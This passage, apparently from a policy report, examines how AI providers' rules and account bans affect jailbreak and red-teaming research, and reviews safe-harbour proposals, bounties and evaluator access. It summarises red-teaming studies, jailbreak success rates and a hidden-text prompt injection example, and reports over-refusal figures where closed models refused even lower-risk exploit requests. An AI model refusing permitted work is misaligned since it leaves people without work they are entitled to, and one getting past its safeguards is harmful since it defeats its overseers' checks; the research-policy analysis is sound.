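These interviews can't show how many people were deterred. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. Neither method was likely to reach someone who had given up after a warning. The interviews also took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and before many of today's rules existed.

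A broader survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), asked chatbot users why they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused. About 14 percent of all participants wanted to explore its capabilities and limits, 13 percent did it for entertainment, and 13 percent wanted specific information. One participant said the chatbot had misread the request and added, "I was doing nothing wrong." Hanna, the teacher, sees her question about a worm the same way. These figures show how common it is to test a model's limits, but they don't measure how many people wanted to and held back.

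Researchers could also change what they report for fear that an unwelcome finding would lose them the account they need for their next study. It is unclear how common this is, because it is hard to find surveys in which evaluators say whether the risk of a sanction has changed their work.

### Changed and abandoned studies

According to discussions that Longpre and colleagues summarised, many researchers wait for someone else to try a kind of test first, then go no further than that person did. Some may choose milder subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. Others may share their results only with close contacts or delay publication. These choices would slow research without ending it, and they wouldn't be obvious to someone reading the final paper.

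Occasionally a paper describes a study that the researchers had to limit. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a red-teamer's instructions affects how many harmful answers a model gives. They had an AI model generate 22,500 attacks from 45 sets of instructions and used the attacks on five open-weight models. They also had authorised access to one company's closed models. They asked several other companies for permission to test their models, received no reply, and left those models out.

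Most of the main results held when the researchers attacked the closed model, though fewer attacks succeeded. They could not check the other companies' closed models. The choice of model affected the results more than the type of harm or the instruction template did, so those models might have shown a different pattern. On one heavily guarded open-weight model, broad requests for physical harm succeeded about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for more specific ones.

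This is clear evidence that providers' rules can narrow a study, but weaker evidence that enforcement does. Feffer and colleagues don't mention fearing a ban. They say they tested only models for which they had a licence or authorisation. A promise not to close their accounts might therefore not have changed their decision, but a reply to their request could have. Four of the nine authors worked at Google, so even researchers with industry connections may fail to get an answer.

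Other researchers run such tests anyway. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested how well the safeguards on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held up over long conversations. It generated adversarial content through the companies' ordinary APIs. Its author did not notify the companies before publishing, reasoning that the flaws were already widely known. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the rules may most affect researchers who are already careful to follow them.

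Longpre and colleagues write that Meta's Llama models were popular because researchers could attack them on their own computers without risking an account. But open-weight models also let researchers examine the model's internal activity and keep using a version after the developer has replaced it, so choosing one is not in itself evidence that a researcher fears losing an account.

Refusals give researchers another reason to avoid closed models, one that would remain even if account sanctions ended. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), five of seven closed models refused every request to write an exploit or a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a security flaw), including 157 requests that the study classed as lower-risk. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that such limits also hinder people who defend networks. Someone who needs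 working code for a legitimate test may switch to an open-weight model to get an answer, as Hugging Face did when it investigated a break-in.

### What a ban on researchers cost at Facebook

Social media offers a better-documented example of lost research. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the personal accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, who studied political advertising on the site. It also cut off their apps, Pages and API access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021).

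The researchers had built a browser extension that collected data about the advertisements Facebook showed its users. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* reports that Facebook said they had programmed it to evade detection and to scrape usernames and profile links. Shortly before the 2020 US election, Facebook had already sent two of the researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, a letter demanding that they stop. Edelson said that the ban came hours after the team had told Facebook they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

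Facebook had suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the ban. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, rejected this on the commission's behalf and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged the claim was inaccurate. Levine added that the agreement "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" (quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Warner, 2021). Facebook may still have been genuinely concerned about privacy, but it chose to act on that concern by closing the accounts.

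The ban affected people who had no part in the dispute. In a statement quoted by Flux (2021), the researchers said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost access to data they got through the project. Some of the lost work measured misinformation about vaccines. According to Verdict, Edelson's team had previously used its access to find flaws in Facebook's public ad library. The ban therefore interrupted outside checks on information Facebook published about itself.

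AI providers have similar power over the people who study their products, but the cases differ in three ways. Facebook could argue that it was protecting other people's data, whereas the logs of Joel, the doctoral student, contain only his own questions and the model's answers. Joel's research could also produce dangerous instructions, which a study of political advertisements would not. Lastly, Facebook's ban interrupted an ongoing record that many others relied on, and an advertisement that nobody recorded may be impossible to recover. If a provider banned Joel, another researcher could usually ask the same model his questions, at least until the provider changed or withdrew it.

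### Why published papers can't settle the question

Researchers continue to publish safety tests of closed models. *aiXamine* (2026) evaluated 121 models in more than 5,000 examinations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok accessed through APIs. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93 percent of the lower-risk requests for a proof of concept but only about 76 percent of the higher-risk ones. Independent testing should find flaws of this kind, and the rules did not prevent the researchers from finding this one.

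Some providers invite attacks on their safeguards and pay for useful reports. Anthropic asked 405 people to red-team an early version of its classifiers, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Many had jailbreaking experience, and some were full-time bug hunters. This makes it hard to argue that the company is hostile to red-teaming as such, though an invitation to attack one safeguard does not permit testing everything else.

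This evidence shows that enforcement has not ended independent research on closed models. Several researchers who warned of a chilling effect in 2024 had themselves published attacks on publicly released models, so a researcher can be worried and carry on. The chilling effect could still be large, because studies that researchers abandoned would be missing from the literature.

The number of published papers can rise even while enforcement discourages a larger share of research, so a rising number does not show that the effect is small. In a hypothetical example, researchers plan 200 studies of closed models in one year, drop 40 because of the rules and publish the other 160. The next year, interest in AI doubles and they plan 400, but they drop 160 because of the rules and publish 240. The number of papers has risen by half, while the share of studies lost has doubled from 20 to 40 percent.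 Someone who saw only the number of papers could not tell this case from one in which researchers had dropped nothing.

### How to measure the effect

A survey could find the missing studies by asking researchers about projects they considered, including those they never began. It should reach people who have left the field and people who still publish in it. The invitation should describe the survey as being about how researchers choose projects, without mentioning sanctions, because people with a grievance would otherwise be more likely to reply.

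Each participant would list the last few projects they had seriously considered, say which they had dropped, and explain why. The survey would ask about the terms of service only after that, because asking first might prompt people to blame the terms for a project they had dropped because it was expensive or dull.

The survey would also need a comparison group, because researchers often abandon projects anyway. This group could consist of studies that use the same closed models for harmless purposes, such as measuring translation quality. If researchers had dropped 30 percent of their adversarial projects and 18 percent of the harmless ones, the 12-percentage-point gap would be a first estimate of the effect of the rules and their enforcement. That estimate would probably be too high, since adversarial projects also run into more refusals and more objections from ethics committees.

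A small experiment within the survey could help separate these causes. Every participant would read the same study proposal and be told that the provider forbids such tests. A random half would also be told that the provider has closed accounts over them, and the other half that it never has. Participants would then say whether they would go ahead with the study. A difference between the halves would show the effect of enforcement, separate from that of the rule. People don't always do what they say they would, but this method wouldn't rely on their memory of why they had dropped a project.

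To find out whether the public had lost any knowledge, the researchers would have to follow up on the abandoned projects. They could ask what each project would have tested, then check whether someone else had published an answer. If another team had published one a month later, the public would have lost very little, even though the original researcher had missed out on a paper.

Another approach is to compare publications before and after a provider changes its rules. The social network X, for example, explicitly banned jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. A researcher could count safety tests of Grok, X's built-in model, before and after that date, and compare them with tests of models whose rules did not change. If tests of Grok rose by 20 percent while tests of the other models rose by 50 percent, there would be a fifth fewer tests of Grok than if they had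 grown at the same rate as the others. The count should use the dates of the experiments, because papers often appear months later.

This change would be difficult to interpret. A year earlier, Grok's maker had already banned attempts to circumvent its safeguards, so the new wording may not have deterred many more people. Around the same time, the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok probably attracted researchers to the model, which could have hidden a chilling effect. Reddit also banned a forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT in December 2025, which may have affected research on one of the models in the comparison. A better test would use several rule changes at different providers, so that a single scandal could not determine the result.

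## What would a safe harbour protect, and would it be abused?

Researchers who fear sanctions have asked providers for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions. A legal safe harbour rules out lawsuits, and a technical one rules out account sanctions. Researchers have made more progress on the legal side, even though the penalty Reid Southen and others faced was losing their accounts.

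### What a tester could be sued or prosecuted for

If Joel, the doctoral student measuring how consistently a model refuses, gets past one of its guardrails without permission, he breaks the provider's terms, and the provider could sue him for breach of contract. If he is in the United States, it might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, companies and others have used this law against security researchers, but how it applies to attacks on AI models is legally complicated.

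The act also carries criminal penalties, but Joel has some protection from them. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". Its definition of good faith is close to IBM's, which depends on the researcher's purpose, whether they avoid harm and how they use the findings. The department's policy applies only to prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

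The policy also might not cover Joel's subject. Refusing harmless questions at random is a flaw in a model, but not obviously a security flaw, and the same is true of racial discrimination. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the flaw-reporting platform HackerOne, said the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

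The third legal risk is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was thinking of digital locks on films and software, but chatbots also run on software that may be copyrighted, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as circumvention.

Some tests could be crimes even if a provider's safe harbour covered them. In some jurisdictions, for example, it can be illegal to ask an image generator for sexual images of children, even to test whether it would refuse. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidance on such testing and protect it by law where appropriate.

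### The Copyright Office's decision of 2024

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201 on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research, asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, including research into toxic, infringing and otherwise harmful outputs. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section also supported an exemption.

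Groups that control copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs were among the opponents. They pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people bypass the copy protection on films. A lawyer for another group of copyright owners said the exemption could apply to "any computer under the sun".

The Librarian denied the exemption in October 2024. The reasoning in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) is nevertheless fairly good news for testers, because Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, concluded that the research probably didn't violate section 1201 in the first place. She considered three kinds of barrier:

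- **Accounts.** A password system is a lock, but someone who signs in with valid details has not broken it, even if they opened the account after a ban or mean to violate the terms.
- **Rate limits.** A limit on how fast a user may send requests does not control access to a work, because it requires users only to refrain from doing something. Spacing out requests to stay under the limit is closer to obeying it than to getting round it.
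- **Guardrails.** A user doesn't need any key to get past a filter, since a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass. The system also appears to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

On this view, a jailbreak is more like talking a clerk into handing something over than like picking a lock.

Perlmutter's other reason was that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem. One study in the record, *MasterKey*, tested jailbreaks on several popular chatbots. It ran only a small test on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and left it out of the main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. The office accepted this as some evidence that account controls had hindered research, but there was no sign that copyright law had deterred anyone. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over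 closed services.

The office was also unconvinced by evidence of a more general fear of section 1201. Longpre and colleagues had cited OpenAI's allegation, in its defence against a copyright suit, that the New York Times had hacked its model. The office called this vague and not clearly linked to section 1201. It did not require proof of an actual lawsuit, but thought the lack of any concrete example was significant when a claim under section 1201 seemed so unlikely to succeed.

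The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the Copyright Office (Federal Register, 2024). It thought that some prompts might count as circumvention, believed the academics who described a chilling effect, and supported an exemption. So although the Copyright Office's reading is persuasive, a court could reach a different one.

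The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the office's decision in reply. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for purposes other than security probably still violates the section, and the decision does not affect the hacking law.

The Librarian and Perlmutter agreed that AI research deserved attention from Congress, since the exemption process deals with locks on copyrighted works and was poorly suited to settling the issue. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office has sorted the next round of requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence. The exemptions will apply from October 2027.

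### Why legal protection doesn't keep an account open

Even if the Justice Department declines to prosecute Joel and a court rules that a jailbreak isn't circumvention, an AI provider can still close his account under its own terms.

On the Copyright Office's reading, Southen did not violate section 1201 by opening new accounts after Midjourney banned him, but Midjourney could still close those accounts, and it did. The office added that its finding was "not an approval of this conduct".

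The copyright owners' lawyer, who opposed the exemption, made the same point at a hearing. If fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping research projects, the lawyer said, "nothing else is going to matter", because the office could not excuse anyone from a contract. Longpre and colleagues had already accepted this, so they asked companies for two promises.

### The two promises that Longpre and colleagues proposed

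A company offering a legal safe harbour would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

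Under the technical promise, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts engaged in such research. It would not restrict research for being against its interests. It would review research proposals through an independent, transparent and timely process, let researchers appeal against restrictions, and reinstate anyone it had penalised for good-faith work. The Knight First Amendment Institute post that announced the proposal lists rate limits among the measures researchers need protection from, so the promise would cover them as well as bans.

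Both promises would cover research into any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. The safe harbours that several AI companies had in 2024 were much narrower and mostly covered traditional security problems, such as break-ins to other people's accounts.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the policy covers
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal
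- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users
- stop as soon as they come across someone else's data, report it and delete their copies

The most important condition of a safe harbour is that the company cannot be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. Longpre and colleagues rejected the "final and sole discretion" that Meta and Anthropic then reserved to decide this, because a company could use it to withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

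### How the technical promise would work

A provider can make the legal promise to everyone and leave a court to decide later who met the conditions. The technical promise is harder to keep, because the provider has to decide what to do about a suspicious account while the requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this, which can also be combined.

A provider could let trusted universities, public bodies or nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the provider could trace requests to it and hold it responsible for misuse. The University of Michigan acted as a similar intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data. The proposal suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which companies already donate computing credits to researchers.

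Alternatively, a provider could review suspensions afterwards. It would publish its criteria, explain its decisions and preferably let someone independent hear the appeals.

In the combined version, Joel would register his study before starting. He would give his name, API key, university, subject and timetable, and list the sensitive topics on which he expected to break the usage policy. If the provider's systems flagged his account, staff would look for his registration and could suspend him if they found none. If they found it, they would check whether he belonged to a recognised institution, whether his violations matched the plan, and whether he had broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early. If they still had doubts, they could suspend him and contact his supervisor. He could then appeal, with a suggested time limit of about 30 days.

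This protects less than the phrase "safe harbour" implies, because a researcher who had registered and followed every rule could still lose access for a month. The legal promise is also supposed to depend on what people do, not who they are, and the combined version departs from that principle. Southen, who worked independently, would probably not have met the requirement to belong to a recognised institution.

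### What companies did in response

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the proposal describes the scope as ambiguous. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if testers immediately reported any forbidden outputs, but it made no explicit legal promise.

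Other companies were less willing. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that some supported the idea, but several had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. The leading companies had promised the White House a year earlier to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to extend the safe harbour for social media research in a proposed law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to cover generative AI. Stanford HAI also urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

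OpenAI's current usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", so Joel would be unwise to rely on the wording OpenAI added in 2024 without first asking the company which document takes precedence.

In 2025 Longpre and many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and legally protect the people who submit them, and a shared way of passing reports on to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If Joel reported one only to Anthropic, users of other models might remain exposed.

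### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne offered its customers the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise to researchers. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service", and support researchers if a third party sues them, according to HackerOne (2026). The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

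The framework protects people according to their conduct, so it could cover an artist or a hobbyist. It also covers activities relevant to Joel, including "safety bypasses" and tests of how robust a model is. HackerOne defines good-faith security research in almost the same words as the Justice Department, and gives extortion as an example of bad faith. The framework probably wouldn't protect Hanna, the teacher who argued about a textbook question, because she wanted an answer and was not testing for a flaw.

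HackerOne's guide also states that a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether research was in good faith. If the two sides can't agree, they should look to established good practice. Protection should begin when the research starts, not when the researcher submits a report, and the company should not withdraw it because of a later disagreement. But HackerOne does not name anyone to settle a dispute, so a company that disagreed with Joel about good practice could keep to its own view.

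Neither HackerOne's announcement nor its guide mentions suspended or closed accounts. The exemption from terms of service may help indirectly, since a provider that has waived its ban on jailbreaking can't easily cite that ban as the reason for closing an account. But providers can cite other reasons, and SpaceXSI's terms don't always require a reason. So a safe harbour would protect Joel much better against a lawsuit than against losing his account.

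A company can also adopt the framework without opening its main product to testing, because adoption doesn't change which systems its programme covers. Researchers therefore have to check both the badge on a company's HackerOne page and the list of covered systems. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but names no company that had adopted the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

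CyberScoop also describes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which allows testers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. This limit suits AI research less well than website security, where one success proves the flaw. Nineteen of Larsen's twenty tries at each harmful request would look unnecessary to someone who wanted only one example.

### The European code of practice

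The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a technical safe harbour. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories commit to giving some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing the model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

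Closing an evaluator's account over an unwelcome paper would presumably count as technical retaliation. But the commitment concerns evaluators the provider has given access to, so Joel, who opened an ordinary account and told nobody, could not safely assume it includes him.

| Source of protection | Whom it protects | Lawsuits by the provider | Account sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | No protection; it limits prosecutions | No protection |
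| Copyright Office decision, 2024 | Anyone using the techniques it considered | Helps against claims under section 1201 | No protection |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Good-faith researchers; recognised institutions for the technical part | Would rule them out | Would limit them and require review |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Evaluators with access from a signatory | Rules out retaliation | Rules out retaliation |
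| HackerOne framework, 2026 | Good-faith researchers, where a company adopts it | Rules them out | Not mentioned in HackerOne's announcement or guide |

### Would abusers claim to be researchers?

Piet, who wants to build a worm, would claim to be a researcher if it helped him. A legal safe harbour would give him little protection, because he would have to justify his conduct in court afterwards. If he had built and released the worm, he could not show that he had avoided harm.

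A technical safe harbour could give an attacker who claims to be a researcher more time before he is suspended. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of his attempts to get malicious code, and each attempt is independent of the others. If the provider suspends him after 5 attempts, he has about a 5 percent chance of getting the code. If his claim delays the suspension until he has made 500, his chance rises above 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones. The actual increase would therefore be smaller, but it could still be large enough to matter.

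The duty to report flaws only partly reduces this risk. Unlike an honest tester, Piet would lose something by reporting a jailbreak, because he might want to use it again. But if he needs only one answer, he can get it first and report the jailbreak afterwards, or never.

The better safeguard is to limit what the promise covers. A provider can promise not to close a registered account over tests that match the plan, but keep its filters on and cap the number of attempts on the most dangerous subjects. This would suit Joel, who is studying refusals and needs the filters to behave as they do for everyone else. It would be less suitable for a red-teamer testing whether a determined attacker can get through on the five-hundredth try. That kind of test justifies closer vetting, because if the provider relaxes the cap for testers, it also relaxes it for anyone who successfully poses as one.

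### Would vetting favour well-connected researchers?

Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that delegated vetting would have severe limitations if companies chose only a few partners or left out the more critical ones. In the discussions they summarised, researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes, and that those without connections might never hear back. When others pointed to the amount of published safety research, Klyman and colleagues replied that much of it came from laboratories with direct links to the companies they were assessing.

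The proposal responds by including nonprofits with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, as well as major universities around the world. This would help, but an organisation responsible for every misuse of its keys has good reason to turn strangers away, and few institutions would vouch for a hobbyist with no degree and an odd idea.

A provider could let people earn protection through their own record. Someone who had reported several real flaws and respected the confidentiality period each time could qualify without belonging to an institution. Abusers can build such a record too, so the provider would be wise to start newcomers with low limits and less dangerous subjects.

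### Would protected research spread dangerous findings?

A tester may produce two kinds of dangerous information: the method that got past a safeguard and the harmful answer. Klyman and colleagues argue that testing "does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and secrecy only hides them from the public.

This is too strong. A well-funded adversary may well find a jailbreak alone, but Piet may not, and with a published method he wouldn't need to. Longpre and colleagues are more cautious in the paper on which their memo is based. They believe the benefits outweigh the risks, but say the trade-offs deserve more empirical analysis.

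The 90-day confidentiality period works best for flaws that a company can repair within that time. Some jailbreaks are like this, such as the one Amazon researchers found in Fable 5. Others may exploit a weakness that several companies' models share, so one company's repair would not protect the rest. A longer delay might then be reasonable, but it should have an end date and a reason that someone outside the company has accepted. Otherwise a company could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never declaring the flaw repaired.

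Confidentiality for 90 days is the wrong rule for harmful answers, because instructions for making a weapon are still dangerous after the period ends. Joel's readers need to know only how often the model gave such instructions. Researchers in the copyright proceeding's record had already shortened or redacted harmful outputs in their papers. A safe harbour could require testers to do the same, and to delete the full text once an independent reviewer has confirmed the result.

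### Registering beforehand or appealing afterwards

If researchers are protected only by a later review, the protection may come too late. If Joel loses access halfway through his study and wins his appeal after 30 days, the provider may have changed the model, and the two halves of his study would no longer be comparable. He also has to take the risk before knowing whether he is protected, so later review does little to help a researcher who is too worried to begin.

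Registration solves both problems for people who can use it, but not for those who find a flaw by accident or have no institution. The provider also learns from the registration which account is Joel's and what he plans to test, so it could treat his account differently or improve the model's answers on that subject before he starts. His results would then not reflect what ordinary users get. A university could avoid this by keeping the plan sealed and showing it to the provider only if the provider flagged the account. The plan would still be dated before his first request.

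To compare the two methods with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 researchers are testing a provider's models and 600 of them register. The provider flags 30 percent of each group, or 300 people in total. Also suppose that registration always prevents a suspension, that everyone who is suspended appeals if they can, and that reviewers reinstate 90 percent of those who appeal after 30 days.

| Protection | Carry on without interruption | Lose 30 days | Lose the account for good |
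|---|---|---|---|
| Registration only | 180 | 0 | 120 |
| Later review only | 0 | 270 | 30 |
| Both | 180 | 108 | 12 |

Registration alone protects more studies from interruption, while later review alone saves more accounts. But later review depends heavily on researchers appealing. If only half of the suspended researchers did, 165 would lose their accounts under later review alone, compared with 120 under registration alone and 66 with both.

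The combination is better than either method alone, but it still interrupts 108 studies in the example. Unless the requests are dangerous in themselves, a provider could reduce this disruption by slowing the account down during the review and keeping the same version of the model available to it until the reviewer decides. An honest researcher would then finish late but with usable data, though an abuser would also get some extra answers, slowly and with the filters still on.

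## Can approved access programmes take the place of protection for everyone?

Providers already let some people do things their rules otherwise forbid. They pay testers who find certain flaws, relax filters for vetted specialists and, since autumn 2026, have let a few organisations examine models from inside the company. These programmes mostly concern hacking, biology and the risks of the most advanced models, so they do not reach everyone with a good reason to test a model. If they did, researchers would have little need for the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

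| Route | Who can join | What the provider relaxes | Limits on publishing | Protection for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Researchers who apply and follow the rules | The ban on testing, for listed flaws | Probably OpenAI's consent | Possibly a safe harbour, depending on whether older rules still apply |
| Private biology bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI | Applicants the company accepts | The ban on jailbreaking, for set questions | Non-disclosure agreement | Implied for authorised tests |
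| Anthropic's research credits | Applicants the company selects | Only the price | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Verification for cybersecurity or life sciences | Vetted users and organisations | Some filters | None mentioned | Fewer blocks, but the usage policy still applies |
| Embedded assessors | Organisations the company chooses | Secrecy about internal models and records | Redactions and other conditions | Depends on the agreement |

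### Bounties for safety flaws

Bug bounties traditionally pay for security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to the news site DIGIT. Particle News reports that it has rewarded 409 issues since April 2023.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety problems that may not count as security flaws. For example, hidden text on a web page might hijack an AI agent and make it leak the user's private information. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

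This bounty would be of little use to Joel, the doctoral student who measures how consistently a model refuses. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from it, including those that only produce information anyone could find with a search engine, such as the answer to his question about a well-known worm. OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but erratic refusals probably have no single remedy.

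The bounty covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to users it suspected of trying to extract such information from o1. A tester who extracts it today could receive a reward or a sanction, depending largely on whether they followed the programme's rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run private biology programmes that accept "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for one and gives accepted testers free use of a model with its normal classifiers switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000. OpenAI's applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account, so someone OpenAI has banned may be unable to apply.

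Participants in either programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those in Anthropic's programme may reveal that they took part, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon, but it also prevents a tester from warning the public if Anthropic is slow to fix the flaw.

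### What OpenAI promises good-faith testers

OpenAI says in its current disclosure policy that it values "hackers acting in good faith" and invites them to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". The policy concerns security and does not mention harmful or biased answers, or what happens to a tester's account. OpenAI tells researchers on a help page that the policy explains how to request authorisation for testing, but the policy only refers them to the bounty programme's page for detailed rules.

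OpenAI used to offer testers more protection. In a July 2024 version of its rules, it promised safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed its policy, even though it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers from its security bounty and asked people to report them on a separate form. The conditions for safe harbour were much like those that Longpre and colleagues proposed, except that testers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

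The 2024 rules also took precedence over any other agreement that conflicted with them. If that provision still applies, Joel could argue that the bounty's rules override the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in OpenAI's usage policy, at least for tests that follow those rules. SecurityWeek reported that the new safety bounty follows the same rules as the security bounty, with several additions. This suggests that the older rules survived in some form, though the provision on precedence may not have.

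### Research credits and verification

Researcher access schemes mainly make research cheaper. Anthropic says its schemes give free credits to people "advancing AI research", and doesn't mention permission to bypass guardrails. Under the rules of its AI for Science programme, Anthropic checks applications for biosecurity risks, treats its judging decisions as final and can disqualify applicants at its sole discretion for bad faith or suspected breaches of the rules. These terms are reasonable for awarding free credits, but would be a poor basis for protecting researchers from bans.

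Verification programmes relax the filters themselves. To explain why they are needed, OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who plans to repair the code or to attack it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026. It is open to paying customers but not to free-plan users. Anthropic's usage policy also names a programme for the life sciences. In a September 2026 email to a participant, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the user's status, and offered a form for reporting blocks on approved work.

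Eligibility can depend on where a researcher uses Claude. People who reach it through another company's product can apply only if that company takes part. A user of the coding tool Cursor asked about this in a forum thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* and learned that only enterprise teams could join, not people on individual plans. The form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* also excludes organisations that have arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data. Anthropic doesn't give a reason there, but misuse would presumably be harder to investigate without records.

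Approval can be quick. Anthropic has aimed to decide within two business days, and one applicant, writing on the security site AppSec Santa (2026), reported being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its instructions that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many people apply, how many it accepts or how long they wait, so outsiders can't tell whether same-day approval is normal. Anthropic already publishes its numbers of bans and appeals, and could add these figures to the same table.

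Verification would not help Joel even if Anthropic accepted him, because his study needs the ordinary filters.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The deepest access goes to a few organisations. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

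Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

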